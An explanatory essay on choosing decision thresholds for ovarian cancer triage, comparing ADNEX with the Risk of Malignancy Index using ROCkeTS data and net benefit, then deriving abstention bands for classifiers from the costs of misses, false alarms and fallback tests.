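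B is the difference that acting now makes to a woman who has cancer. It is easy to overestimate if we treat it as the value of her life. If earlier treatment made no difference, B would be zero, the threshold would be 100%, and no test result could justify acting. Screening faces a similar difficulty, since UKCTOCS found cancers earlier without significantly reducing deaths. The case for a substantial B is stronger in triage. Sundar and colleagues cite evidence that women with ovarian cancer live longer when a specialist cancer surgeon performs the first operation, and the purpose of referral is to send them to one.

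The formula also needs a calibrated risk, or the doctor will be acting at a different threshold from the one she chose.

### Different steps, different women

Each step has its own H and B, and so its own threshold. In an invented example, a needless referral has a harm of 1 and referring a woman with cancer has a benefit of 9, so the threshold for referral is 10%. A repeat blood test does a healthy woman far less harm, say 0.05. Its benefit to a woman with cancer is also smaller, say 5, because the second test may miss the tumour too. The threshold for the repeat test is then 0.05 ÷ 5.05, or about 1%. Removing an ovary might have a harm of 10 and, compared with close monitoring, a benefit of 30, for a threshold of 25%. A predicted risk of 12% can therefore justify a referral but not an operation.

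H therefore depends on what a positive result leads to. *A Cost Consequence Analysis of Seven Diagnostic Strategies for Ovarian Cancer* (Perry, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a British pathway in which a woman with a high score goes to a cancer centre for surgery, while a woman with a middling score often has surgery at a local hospital. The threshold often determines who operates and how extensively, rather than whether she has surgery, so counting every false positive as a needlessly removed ovary would overstate H.

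Menopause changes both H and B. Surgery can end a younger woman's fertility, and 90 of the 1,211 premenopausal women in Sundar and colleagues' study were trying to conceive. If this harm doubled H and left B unchanged, a threshold of 10% would rise to 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18%. But a younger woman can also gain more years of life from a cure, which raises B. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), the full guideline on referral, uses this argument to justify acting on lower risks in children and young people. For referral, the two effects may roughly cancel out. For removing both ovaries, a higher threshold seems right before menopause because the extra harm is so large. The rarity of cancer in younger women does not justify a higher threshold, because their predicted risks already reflect it.

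### The ROCkeTS comparison

The ROCkeTS study tested how several triage tools perform at the cut-offs doctors use. Sundar and colleagues published the results for premenopausal women in the *BMJ* in January 2026. The women had come to 23 British hospitals with symptoms and either a raised CA125 or an abnormal scan. They gave blood and had an ultrasound scan, usually from a non-expert sonographer whose training in the standard terms was a day in the classroom, some online teaching and an exam. The researchers compared each tool's result with the pathologist's findings or, if the woman had not had surgery, with her health 12 months later.

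The researchers had expected 10% of the women to have ovarian cancer. An interim count found only 3%, too few to compare sensitivities, so from June 2018 they recruited only women who were about to have surgery. Of the 857 women recruited before that change, 49 (5.7%) had ovarian cancer. The main analysis covers 799 of the 857, leaving out 58 of the others, mostly women with borderline tumours, cancers that had spread from elsewhere or no clear diagnosis.

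The existing British standard is the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), which multiplies three numbers:

RMI = ultrasound score × menopausal score × CA125

The ultrasound score is 0 if the scan shows none of five suspicious features, 1 if it shows one, and 3 if it shows two or more. The menopausal score is 1 before menopause and 3 after. To reach the cut-off of 250, a premenopausal woman with one suspicious feature needs a CA125 of 250, and one with two or more needs about 84. If she has none, her index is zero whatever her CA125 level. Since CA125 identifies only about half of early ovarian cancers, the index will miss many of them.

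The table gives results for the index, ADNEX and three other tools. The simple rules risk model converts ten ultrasound features into a risk, and ROMA combines CA125 with HE4.

| Tool and cut-off | Cancers found | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX, 3% | 43 of 46 | 311 of 571 | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| ADNEX, 10% | 41 of 46 | 142 of 571 | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| Simple rules risk model, 10% | 39 of 47 | 149 of 621 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
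| ROMA, 11.4% | 38 of 48 | 189 of 702 | 79.2% | 73.1% |
| CA125, 87 units | 27 of 49 | 82 of 746 | 55.1% | 89.0% |
| RMI, 250 | 20 of 47 | 22 of 625 | 42.6% | 96.5% |

The study also included the original simple rules, a checklist that was inconclusive for 120 women. Sundar and colleagues recommend replacing the index with ADNEX at 10%. ADNEX found about twice as many of the cancers as the index but produced more than six times as many false positives. Sensitivity and specificity cannot show whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra false positives.

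### Net benefit

Net benefit puts cancers found and false positives on one scale, using the weight that the action threshold implies. If t is the threshold and n the number of women tested,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold t of 10%, t ÷ (1 − t) is one ninth, so nine false positives cancel out one cancer found. Referring no one has a net benefit of zero.

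The tools had results for different numbers of women, so to compare them fairly, each one's sensitivity and specificity are applied to the same group, the 799 women with 49 cancers. Per 1,000 women in this group, 61 have cancer and 939 do not. ADNEX at 10% would find about 55 of the cancers and produce 233 false positives. Subtracting a ninth of the false positives from the cancers found leaves about 29 per 1,000 women, a net benefit of 0.029. The index at 250 would find 26 cancers and produce 33 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.022. The difference of 0.006 (before rounding) is equivalent to finding about six more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra false positives.

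By the same calculation, the simple rules risk model scores 0.026, and CA125 alone with a cutoff of 87 units scores 0.022, the same as the index. ROMA scores slightly lower, at 0.020, even though it finds nearly twice as many cancers as the index.

A doctor who is more concerned about false positives will give them more weight. The next table shows the net benefit per 1,000 women when only this weight changes and both cut-offs stay the same.

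| Threshold that sets the weight | Needless referrals equal to one missed cancer | ADNEX at 10% | RMI at 250 | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 52 | 26 | 52 |
| 3% | 32 | 47 | 25 | 32 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 22 | −43 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 13 | 20 | −104 |
| 20% | 4 | −4 | 18 | −173 |

The order of ADNEX and the index reverses at a threshold of about 12%. ADNEX at 10% finds about 29 more cancers per 1,000 women than the index at 250, but it also gives 200 more false positives, or about seven for each extra cancer. ADNEX is therefore the better choice for anyone who would accept more than seven needless referrals to avoid missing one cancer; otherwise, the index is better. If a missed cancer is as bad as 99 needless referrals, ADNEX does no better than referring every woman.

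Despite the reversal, ADNEX may be no worse than the index for a cautious referrer, because a doctor with a threshold of 15% would raise ADNEX's cut-off from 10% to 15% and so refer fewer healthy women. A decision curve accounts for this by plotting a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, moving the cut-off to match each threshold. It also shows the net benefit of referring everyone and of referring no one. Sundar and colleagues could not use decision curves to compare ADNEX with the index because the index's score has no fixed meaning as a probability.

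Missing results add some doubt. ADNEX had no result for three of the 49 women with cancer and 179 of the 750 without it, so cancers are overrepresented among the 617 women it assessed. In that group, ADNEX found 22 more cancers than the index and gave 121 more false positives, or 5.5 for each extra cancer. That ratio would put the reversal at about 15% instead of 12%. The 12% figure is the better guide to a whole clinic if the women without results resembled the others. The tools' accuracy changed little when the researchers filled in the missing results statistically.

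The small number of cancers is a more serious weakness. ADNEX's lead in sensitivity was 48 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 31 to 64. It needs a lead of about 36 points to match the index at the 10% weighting. Because the interval extends below 36, the data favour ADNEX but don't prove it is the better choice.

### A lower cut-off, a second step and women past menopause

Some doctors use ADNEX with a 3% cut-off to miss fewer cancers. In ROCkeTS, lowering the cut-off from 10% to 3% found two more cancers and added 169 false positives, or about 85 for each extra cancer. Acting at a 3% risk means accepting at most about 32 false positives for each cancer found. Of the women whose predicted risk lay between 3% and 10%, 1.2% had ovarian cancer, almost the same as the 1.1% among women below 3%. Two cancers are too few to be conclusive, and the comparison is slightly biased against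 ADNEX because its predicted risk includes borderline tumours and cancers that have spread to the ovary, which the main analysis left out. Even so, these results give little reason to prefer the lower cut-off in premenopausal women.

Adding a step before the model looks more promising. Sundar and colleagues suggest that the sonographer first set aside women whose scans look plainly benign, then apply ADNEX at 10% to the rest. They cite a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 85.6% for the two steps together. If those figures held for the women in ROCkeTS, each extra cancer detected would bring between three and four extra false positives, and the index would do better only above a threshold of about 22%. But the figures come from other studies, and ROCkeTS did not test the first step. Sundar and colleagues also suggest an MRI scan for women with an ADNEX risk between 10% and 50%, to spare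 some of them an operation.

*Risk-prediction models in postmenopausal patients with symptoms of suspected ovarian cancer* (Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also recommended ADNEX at 10% for women past menopause, because it was more sensitive than the index at 250, though somewhat less specific. This part of ROCkeTS included 1,242 women, 17.3% of whom had ovarian cancer.

ADNEX's advantage over the index is less clear after menopause. Perry and colleagues modelled the costs and outcomes of each tool from the ROCkeTS data, with the index threshold at 200 rather than 250. Their results imply that in postmenopausal women ADNEX at 10% has a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 59%, against 85% and 84% for the index. Per 1,000 women, ADNEX finds 22 more cancers and gives 207 more false positives, or just over nine for each extra cancer. At a 10% threshold the two tools therefore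 have practically the same net benefit, 0.155 for ADNEX and 0.156 for the index. The index does much better in these women than in younger women, partly because it triples postmenopausal women's scores. On these figures, the case for choosing ADNEX at 10% over the index is stronger before menopause than after it, unless a missed cancer counts for more than nine needless referrals.

### The British 3% standard

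British family doctors work to a much lower threshold than hospital specialists. Since 2015, NICE has used a 3% risk of cancer as the basis for its advice on urgently referring adults. Earlier guidance had rarely recommended referral below 5%. The guideline group wanted faster diagnosis and says that patients' views were central to its choice. It weighed faster diagnosis against clinic capacity and the anxiety and side effects of further tests, but had no strong economic studies to use. It considered varying the threshold by cancer but decided not to, partly because earlier detection had no proven benefit for many of the deadliest cancers.

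An opinion piece in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, complained that the group had not presented "a cogent argument" for 3%. That is a little harsh, since the guideline gives reasons. But it does not say how many needless referrals are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer, and a 3% threshold implies that 32 are.

NICE also states the standard as a positive predictive value, which is the average risk among everyone who tests positive. An action threshold is the risk of a woman who only just qualifies, which can be much lower. NICE's 2026 review includes CA125 cut-offs that correspond to particular predicted risks at each age. For women in their sixties, a reading of 22 corresponds to a risk of about 1%, but 8.4% of those with a reading of 22 or more had cancer, because the group includes women with very high readings. If NICE had lowered the cut-off until only 3% of the women above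 it had cancer, those just above it would have had risks well under 1%.

Funston and colleagues built a model from age and CA125 in 29,962 women with symptoms, 279 of whom had ovarian cancer. Referring women at a predicted risk of 1%, instead of at a CA125 of 35, raised sensitivity from 78.5% to 86.4% and lowered specificity from 94.5% to 89.1%. Of the additional women the model picked out, one in 74 had cancer. Whether to adopt the lower threshold depends on that figure, which the cancer rate among all women above the threshold would hide.

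In April 2026 NICE replaced the single CA125 cut-off with one for each age group. According to NICE's *Quality statement 2* (2025), updated to match, a woman with persistent symptoms should have an ultrasound scan within two weeks if her CA125 reaches the figure for her age:

| Age | CA125 that leads to an urgent scan (IU/ml) |
|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 35 |
| 50 to 59 | 31 |
| 60 to 69 | 24 |
| 70 to 79 | 25 |
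| 80 and over | 31 |

If the scan suggests cancer, her doctor refers her urgently. For women under 40, NICE's committee judged CA125 too inaccurate to base decisions on.

From the age of 50, the new cut-offs correspond to a predicted risk of 1.4%, which implies accepting about 70 needless scans to avoid missing one cancer. A threshold below 3% makes sense because a scan does less harm than a referral, but cost determined the exact figure. The committee first considered cut-offs that would send women for a scan at a risk of about 1%. An economic model put their cost at £25,712 for each quality-adjusted life year gained (a year of life, counted as less than one if the person is in poor health), above NICE's lower limit of £20,000. The cut-offs the committee chose cost £12,593 for each quality-adjusted life year and need about £2.45 million a year in extra funding instead of £5.9 million.

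The committee did not apply its economic rule to younger women. In women under 50, age-based cut-offs would have saved about £35,000 for each life year lost, which counts as good value by NICE's standard. They would also have missed more cancers, which the committee found unacceptable. It kept the cut-off of 35 for women in their forties, although fewer than 3% of those who reach it have ovarian cancer.

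Hospital guidance does not yet reflect ROCkeTS. In April 2026, NICE moved its advice for family doctors out of its ovarian cancer guideline but kept the section on hospital diagnosis, which uses the index with a threshold of 250. In the consultation responses published as NICE's *Suspected Cancer* (2026), the British Gynaecological Cancer Society objected that requesting a scan without defining an abnormal one was like requesting a CA125 test without a cut-off. The University of Birmingham, where Sundar works, protested that NICE had excluded ROCkeTS from its review. NICE replied that ADNEX and similar tools are used mainly in hospitals, so they fell outside an update on referral by family doctors. It added that it was considering whether to revise its separate guidance on hospital tests.

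### Who should set the threshold

A national body such as NICE can count costs that neither a patient nor her doctor sees. Perry and colleagues estimate that, for women before menopause, using ADNEX at 10% instead of the index at 200 costs about £1,540 more per woman and lowers the share who die of ovarian cancer within a year from 1.17% to 1.06%. Lowering ADNEX's cut-off to 3% costs about another £970 per woman and lowers that share only to 1.05%. Their model stops at 12 months, so it probably understates the benefit of early diagnosis. But the national body still has to decide whether the money would help other patients more. A national threshold also means that women with the same risk receive the same offer wherever they live.

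A hospital has local information that a national committee lacks. A false positive does less harm where a woman can have an MRI scan within a week than where she must wait two months, so H is lower and the threshold should be too. NICE's committee acknowledged that doctors in deprived areas may choose to refer at a lower threshold, because their patients often come later and with more advanced disease. But a hospital may also raise its threshold to shorten a queue and present the change as a clinical judgement, so any hospital that departs from the national figure should have to say what differs locally.

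The patient has the strongest claim to set the threshold, since the harm and the benefit are mostly hers. In *Preferences for cancer investigation*, Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues asked 3,469 people at English general practices to imagine having symptoms that carried a 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% risk of bowel, lung or pancreatic cancer. In the first case they read, 88% chose to have tests. Banks and colleagues conclude that people want testing at much lower risks than the British guidelines of the time required. Funston and colleagues cite the study as their reason for examining a 1% threshold.

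The answers are weaker evidence about ovarian cancer than they look. Participants were choosing whether to have hypothetical tests, not whether to lose an ovary. Across the three cancers combined, their willingness to be tested barely changed between a risk of 1% and one of 10%. Perhaps most of them had a threshold below 1%, or perhaps they wanted certainty and paid little attention to the number. In either case, a surgeon can't infer from these answers what a 34-year-old woman who hopes to have children would choose at a risk of 12%.

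Who should set the threshold probably depends on the step. A scan or a referral does each woman little harm but uses appointments that others need, so it is reasonable to set a national default and let local services depart from it if they explain why. An operation mainly affects the woman who has it, so her surgeon should tell her the risk and how uncertain it is, and let her decide whether it justifies surgery. The surgeon can do this only if the software shows the risk. If a classifier reports only "positive" or "negative", its developer has already chosen a threshold for her, often 0.5.

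## Abstention and how its thresholds are chosen

With a single action threshold, every woman gets a positive or negative verdict. At a threshold of 10%, a predicted risk of 9.9% leads to a negative verdict and one of 10.1% to a positive verdict, though the two risks are nearly the same. A classifier can instead abstain, or withhold a verdict, usually for women whose predicted risk lies in a middle range called the abstention band. These women go to a fallback, such as a repeat blood test or an expert's scan. Anyone setting the band's two thresholds has to weigh the burden of the fallback as well as the harm from errors.

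### What counts as abstention

Abstention differs from a technical failure because a classifier abstains after assessing a woman, whereas a technical failure means there is no assessment. During UKCTOCS, for example, the laboratory discarded any blood sample that had waited more than 56 hours for processing (Menon et al., 2025), and the woman gave another.

A low-confidence result such as "benign, 60% certain" is still a verdict that the doctor may act on, so it does not count as abstention. The label "indeterminate" can also mislead. In OvaWatch it describes a positive result, since the developers counted those scores as positive when they calculated the test's sensitivity.

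An intermediate risk category can be hard to distinguish from abstention. The doctor learns that the risk is moderate, and the category usually has its own next step. If that step is a decisive further test, the category works the same way as an abstention band. But a classifier can also abstain for reasons unrelated to moderate risk. For example, it might give no result for a pregnant woman, whatever her predicted risk, because its training data included no pregnant women.

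### ROCA's middle band

Ovarian screening has had something close to an abstention band since UKCTOCS began in 2001. After each annual CA125 test, the ROCA algorithm classed a woman's risk as normal, intermediate or elevated. Women at normal risk returned to annual screening, those at intermediate risk had another CA125 test 12 weeks later, and those at elevated risk had a CA125 test and a scan six weeks later (Menon, Ryan and colleagues, 2015, *Risk Algorithm Using Serial Biomarker Measurements Doubles the Number of Screen-Detected Cancers*).

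The investigators set these bands by workload, aiming for about 15% of women in the intermediate group and 2% in the elevated group. They began with cut-offs of 1 in 1,818 and 1 in 500. In April 2005, after analysing trial results, they lowered them to 1 in 3,500 and 1 in 1,000 to keep to those shares. The text of the 2025 report gives the same figures, but its flow chart starts the elevated group at 1 in 500, which is probably why accounts of ROCA differ.

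After the first round of screening, 29,584 of 296,911 annual screens (10.0%) led to a repeat test, fewer than the planned 17%. Of the 46,237 women who took part in these later rounds, 44% had at least one repeat test.

Within a year of their last test, 155 of the women were diagnosed with invasive epithelial cancer, the main kind of ovarian cancer. At the annual test, ROCA had put 97 of them in the elevated group, 38 in the intermediate group and 20 in the normal group, so its sensitivity was 87.1% counting the first two groups together. About one in 220 of the screens that led to a repeat test came from a woman with one of these cancers, compared with about one in 13,400 of the other screens. Sending every woman with a raised risk straight to surgery would have been indefensible, and returning the intermediate group to annual screening would have missed a quarter of the cancers. After repeat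 testing, the 29,584 screens led to 640 operations, which found 133 of the 155 cancers.

A fixed CA125 cut-off of 22 would have led to repeat tests after nearly the same share of screens (9.7%) but would have flagged only 66.5% of the cancers. This comparison somewhat favours ROCA, because any cancer found through ROCA counted, while one it missed counted only if it was diagnosed within a year. When Menon and colleagues included cancers diagnosed up to two years after the last test, the sensitivity of the whole screening strategy fell from 85.8% to 74.4%.

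Repeat testing also delayed surgery for women in the intermediate group. The median wait from annual test to surgery was 20 weeks among women whose cancer was detected by screening, but 30 weeks among those whose CA125 was in the normal range, because they were more likely to have had an intermediate result first. Menon and colleagues cite an estimate that ovarian cancers double in size every two and a half months, so a 12-week wait is long enough for one doubling. They suggest repeating the test sooner or measuring HE4 in the original sample.

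### What happens when a study leaves out the undecided

The simple rules, developed by the International Ovarian Tumour Analysis (IOTA) group, are an ultrasound checklist with an explicit way to abstain. They list five features that suggest a benign mass and five that suggest a malignant one. If a mass has features from only one list, the rules classify it accordingly. If it has features from both lists or neither, the result is inconclusive.

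In the ROCkeTS study of premenopausal women, Sundar and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 95.2% for the simple rules. These figures look better than those for any other tool in the study, but they exclude 120 women with inconclusive results.

| Result of the simple rules | Women with ovarian cancer | Women without it | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 24 | 25 | 49% |
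| Inconclusive | 15 | 105 | 12.5% |
| Benign | 8 | 496 | 1.6% |
| Missing | 2 | 124 | 1.6% |

The rules were inconclusive for 15 of the 47 women with cancer who had a result, and the 75.0% is 24 of the other 32. Counting all 47, the rules classified 51% of the cancers as malignant. The Risk of Malignancy Index detected 43%, so most of the rules' apparent lead of 32 percentage points comes from excluding the women with inconclusive results.

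Leaving out patients at random would not change a test's accuracy on average, but Sundar and colleagues point out that inconclusive results are seldom random, because they tend to come from women whose masses are hard to diagnose by any method. In the study's data, the index detected 15 of the 32 cancers that the simple rules had classified, but only five of the 15 that the rules had not. Women with missing results had a cancer rate no higher than that of women whose masses were classified as benign under the rules. Pooling missing and inconclusive results would therefore have hidden the group most in need of another test.

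Treating every inconclusive result as positive would give a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 79.2%. This is close to the performance of the simple rules risk model, which uses the same features to give every woman a percentage risk. A study of a tool that abstains should therefore report how many women with and without cancer it left undecided, and how the fallback performed on them.

### The cost rule

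The last section derived a single action threshold from the harm of acting needlessly and the benefit of acting in time. The abstention band follows from the same reasoning with one more cost. Let M be the cost of missing a cancer, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of the fallback. For a woman whose risk is p, the expected costs are:

negative verdict: p × M

positive verdict: (1 − p) × F

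abstention: R

Abstention is the cheapest choice when R is less than both p × M and (1 − p) × F, which gives

R ÷ M < p < 1 − R ÷ F

If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, M is 9 and F is 1. Without abstention, these weights give a threshold of 10%. If the fallback is an expert's scan, a weight of 0.2 means that a doctor would accept five scans to avoid one false alarm, or 45 to avoid one miss. The abstention band then runs from 0.2 ÷ 9, or 2.2%, to 1 − 0.2, or 80%.

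The band is wide because a scan has an expected loss of only 0.2. For a woman with a 12% risk, the expected loss is 0.88 for a positive verdict and 1.08 for a negative one, so a scan is the best choice. At a risk of 1%, a negative verdict has an expected loss of 0.09, which is lower than the scan's, so a scan is not worthwhile. At 90%, a positive verdict has an expected loss of 0.1, and the woman should go straight to a cancer surgeon.

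The abstention band always includes the single threshold but is rarely centred on it. Its lower edge depends on how bad a miss is, and its upper edge on how bad a false alarm is. Raising the penalty for the fallback narrows the band from both sides. With a miss penalty (M) of 9 and a false-alarm penalty (F) of 1, the band disappears when the fallback penalty (R) reaches 0.9, because an immediate verdict is then just as good even for a woman whose cancer risk is 10%, the single threshold.

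Sundar and colleagues proposed offering an MRI scan to women with an ADNEX risk between 10% and 50%. This is a band of this kind, but it starts at the single threshold instead of below it. An upper edge of 50% implies an R of 0.5, and with M at 9 the lower edge would then be 5.6%. The ROCkeTS results suggest that starting at 10% is still reasonable, because finding each ovarian cancer among women with predicted risks between 3% and 10% would have taken about 85 MRI scans, and these values of R and M justify only 18. Like the single threshold, the band needs calibrated risks.

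### When the fallback makes mistakes

The simple version of the rule assumes that the fallback settles the case. Real fallbacks sometimes miss cancers and raise false alarms of their own. If the fallback has sensitivity s and specificity q, then

cost of abstention = R + p × (1 − s) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × F

and the edges of the band become

lower edge = [R + (1 − q) × F] ÷ [s × M + (1 − q) × F]

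upper edge = (q × F − R) ÷ [q × F + (1 − s) × M]

The table keeps M at 9 and F at 1 and compares a perfect fallback with one as accurate as the expert ultrasound examiners in Christiansen and colleagues' study (82.4% sensitivity and 82.7% specificity).

| Cost of the fallback (R) | Band if the fallback never errs | Band if it is as accurate as the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% to 95% | 2.9% to 32% |
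| 0.2 | 2.2% to 80% | 4.9% to 26% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% to 50% | 8.9% to 14% |
| 0.8 | 8.9% to 20% | No band |

An imperfect fallback moves the upper edge of the abstention range most, because abstaining can turn a correct positive verdict into a miss. A woman with a risk of 60% would go to a surgeon if the classifier gave a verdict, but if it abstains, an expert's scan might wrongly clear her.

This happened to two women in UKCTOCS. ROCA put one woman's risk at 1 in 4, but her CA125 was only 29 and a pelvic MRI was normal, so her doctors returned her to annual screening. Eight months later she had symptoms and stage III cancer. The other woman had an intermediate risk at her annual test and again at her first repeat. Her second repeat was normal, and she too returned to annual screening. Eleven months later she had stage IV cancer.

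Even the right-hand column of the table may make the abstention band too wide, because it uses the experts' accuracy across all the masses they judged. Women in the band are likely to be harder to diagnose than average, as were the women for whom the simple rules were inconclusive. A slow fallback also narrows the band. If the delay does a woman with cancer a tenth as much harm as a missed diagnosis, it affects the thresholds as much as if the fallback missed one cancer in ten.

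### Chow's rule and misleading confidence

The idea of letting a classifier abstain goes back to C. K. Chow, who published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) gives his rule in its modern form. If each error has a loss of 1 and each abstention a loss of c, the classifier should abstain when its highest probability for any diagnosis is below 1 − c. With only two diagnoses, it abstains when p lies between c and 1 − c, which is what the cost rule gives when M and F are both 1. In that case, abstaining never lowers the expected loss if c is one half or more, since choosing the likelier diagnosis is wrong at most half the time.

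Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* that Chow's rule doesn't distinguish between kinds of error and is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. Many programs still use a version of the rule that defines confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p and abstains when it falls below a set threshold, often without anyone having decided that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

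For ovarian cancer this is a serious mistake. A 10% risk of cancer counts as 90% confidence that the woman is healthy, so a program that abstains below 80% confidence would give her a negative result, as it would every woman with a risk of up to 20%. At the costs used above, a negative result at a risk of 15% has an expected cost of 1.35, nearly seven times the cost of the scan the woman would miss.

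Raising the required confidence does not solve the problem. To abstain on women with risks as low as 2.2%, the program would have to require 97.8% confidence. It would then also withhold a positive verdict from a woman with a 95% risk, who should see a surgeon without waiting for another test. Entropy, another popular measure of uncertainty, has the same flaw when there are two diagnoses, because it also treats risks of 10% and 90% as equally uncertain.

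In screening, a rule that abstains when confidence is low would rarely abstain on the women who need further testing. The 38 women with cancer in ROCA's intermediate group all had estimated risks below 1 in 500 at their annual test, which amounts to more than 99.8% confidence that each was cancer-free. Setting two separate thresholds on the risk itself, as ROCA did, solves this problem.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that links them

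Coverage is the share of patients for whom a classifier gives a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those patients. As the classifier abstains more often, coverage falls, and selective risk should fall too if it abstains on the patients it would have misclassified. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised this trade-off in 2010. To plot it as a risk-coverage curve, a researcher ranks patients by the classifier's confidence in its predictions, from highest to lowest, then calculates the error rate among the top 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%.

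*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) reports how abstention at one setting changed a classifier's error rate. The classifier made 34 errors on 1,000 brain images, an error rate of 3.40%. Its predictions were withheld for 18 images where confidence was low or entropy was high, and 12 of those predictions were wrong. The remaining 982 images had 22 errors, or 2.24%, so abstaining on 1.8% of the images lowered the error rate by 1.16 percentage points. Withholding 18 predictions at random would have left the error rate unchanged on average, and withholding 18 wrong predictions would have lowered it to 1.63%.

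This is a good result for very few abstentions, but the rule missed 22 of the 34 errors because those predictions were too confident. The result may also be optimistic. Alshamlan acknowledges that the study has no record of which images were used to choose the thresholds, and that the data did not identify patients, so images of one person may have been in both the training and test sets. The study also did not keep the individual probabilities, so nobody can plot the rest of the curve or check whether a stricter rule would have caught many more errors.

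Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, plotted selective risk against coverage for 917 images of cells from cervical smears. They compared a single neural network with the average of two networks. Accuracy was similar, at 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the pair, but their curves differed greatly. With the images ranked from most to least confident, the single network's first error came after 18.3% of them and the pair's after 72.8%. The area under the curve, which summarises selective risk over all levels of coverage (lower is better), was 0.0045 for the single network and 0.0022 for the pair.

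A laboratory would choose the pair on this evidence and let it classify nearly three quarters of the images unaided. But the pair missed 14 abnormal cells and raised 11 false alarms, while the single network missed 10 and raised 21. If both had to classify every image, the single network would be better for anyone who considers a miss more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The curve cannot show this because it counts every error equally, as Albzour and Lam point out. The pair was also slightly less well calibrated, which shows that a network can rank its own errors better but estimate risk worse.

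The point at which the first error appears is also unstable, since one confident mistake can move it a long way. Three quarters of the images showed abnormal cells, whereas most samples in a screening laboratory are normal. In ovarian screening the curve would be nearly useless, because a program that called everyone healthy would score almost perfectly. Albzour and Lam suggest replacing the error rate with a measure of clinical cost.

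### Setting the band from stated costs

A hospital can set an abstention band from stated penalties for errors and abstentions, a target error rate, a statistical guarantee or the number of patients the fallback can take. Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used stated penalties in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, an examination of the bladder with a small camera. They asked four of OpenAI's general-purpose models to estimate the probability that each image showed a malignant tumour. They set the penalty at 2 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for an abstention, then searched in steps of one percentage point for the two thresholds with the lowest total penalty.

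For GPT-5 with the most detailed instructions, the chosen thresholds were 5% and 85%, while the cost rule gives 7.5% and 85%. The difference in the lower threshold could be due to imperfect calibration, or to chance, since the search used only 287 images.

With these thresholds, GPT-5 gave a verdict on 62.0% of 1,433 images taken under ordinary white light, and 98.1% of those verdicts were correct. When it had to classify every image, it was right 86.7% of the time. The total cost, estimated from the published rates, would be about 350 for forcing a verdict on every image at a 50% cut-off, 215 for sending every image to a urologist, and about 105 for using the band.

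The same rates imply that the images left for a urologist were mostly benign. GPT-5 classified about three quarters of the malignant images but only about two fifths of the benign ones. In a clinic where most images are benign, coverage would probably be well below 62%.

The 98.1% looks better than it is because all 1,433 images came from 23 patients and include the 287 that the researchers used to choose the thresholds. The costs also assume that a urologist's review is never wrong, yet Prat and colleagues cite miss rates of 10% to 30% for white-light cystoscopy. If the review missed 20% of tumours and caused no false alarms, the cost rule would narrow the band to between 9% and 61%.

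For the smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, the lowest-cost policy was to abstain on every image. This result is useful, although Prat and colleagues call it a trivial solution, because it shows that at those costs a urologist should read all the images and the hospital has no use for the model. A method based only on the accuracy of the model's verdicts could have selected a few easy images and made the model look good.

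Stated costs are the best starting point because they make the judgement open to challenge. Nobody can measure them precisely, so a hospital can try a range of values. If M could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 20, with R at 0.2, the lower edge could be anywhere from 4% to 1%, and the hospital should find out how many of its patients have predicted risks in that range.

### Target error rates and guarantees

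A hospital can set a target error rate instead of specifying how bad each outcome is. It decides, for example, that no more than 1% of verdicts may be wrong, and chooses the band with the highest coverage that meets this target. Like the risk-coverage curve, a single target for all errors does not distinguish missed cancers from false alarms, so negative and positive verdicts need separate targets. In ROCkeTS, 1.6% of the women whose masses the simple rules classified as benign had cancer, and 51% of those whose masses were classified as malignant did not. A clinic that wanted fewer than 1% of its negative verdicts to be wrong would have to treat more of the apparently benign masses as inconclusive.

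Meeting a target in one study does not show that the true error rate is below it. For the simple rules' benign verdicts, the 95% confidence interval around the 1.6% error rate extends to 3.1%. Albzour and Lam credit Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) with a method that accounts for this uncertainty when choosing a threshold for neural networks. The developer tries a series of thresholds on patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used in training. For each threshold, she calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate among patients who receive a verdict, widening the limits to allow for the number of thresholds tried. Among the thresholds whose limits are below the target, she keeps the one with the highest coverage.

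This guarantee concerns the share of verdicts that are wrong, so it depends on how common the cancer is among the women tested, unlike the guarantee from conformal prediction with a separate cut-off for each diagnosis.

Such a guarantee requires a lot of data when it covers only negative results. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of women with negative results have cancer, a developer needs a sample of about 300 such women, none of whom has cancer. A limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 women, and a limit of one in 3,500, ROCA's lower cut-off, requires about 10,500. If one woman in the sample does have cancer, the required number rises by more than half. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only for women like those in the sample.

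### The capacity of the fallback

ROCA's investigators based their cut-offs on the number of women they could recall. This is practical, since women are left waiting if the fallback is overwhelmed, but it still implicitly weighs missed cancers against repeat tests. If the lower edge is R ÷ M, one missed cancer equates to 1,818 repeat blood tests under ROCA's original cut-off of 1 in 1,818, and to 3,500 under the later one. The change was meant to keep the workload at its planned level, but it almost doubled the weight given to a missed cancer.

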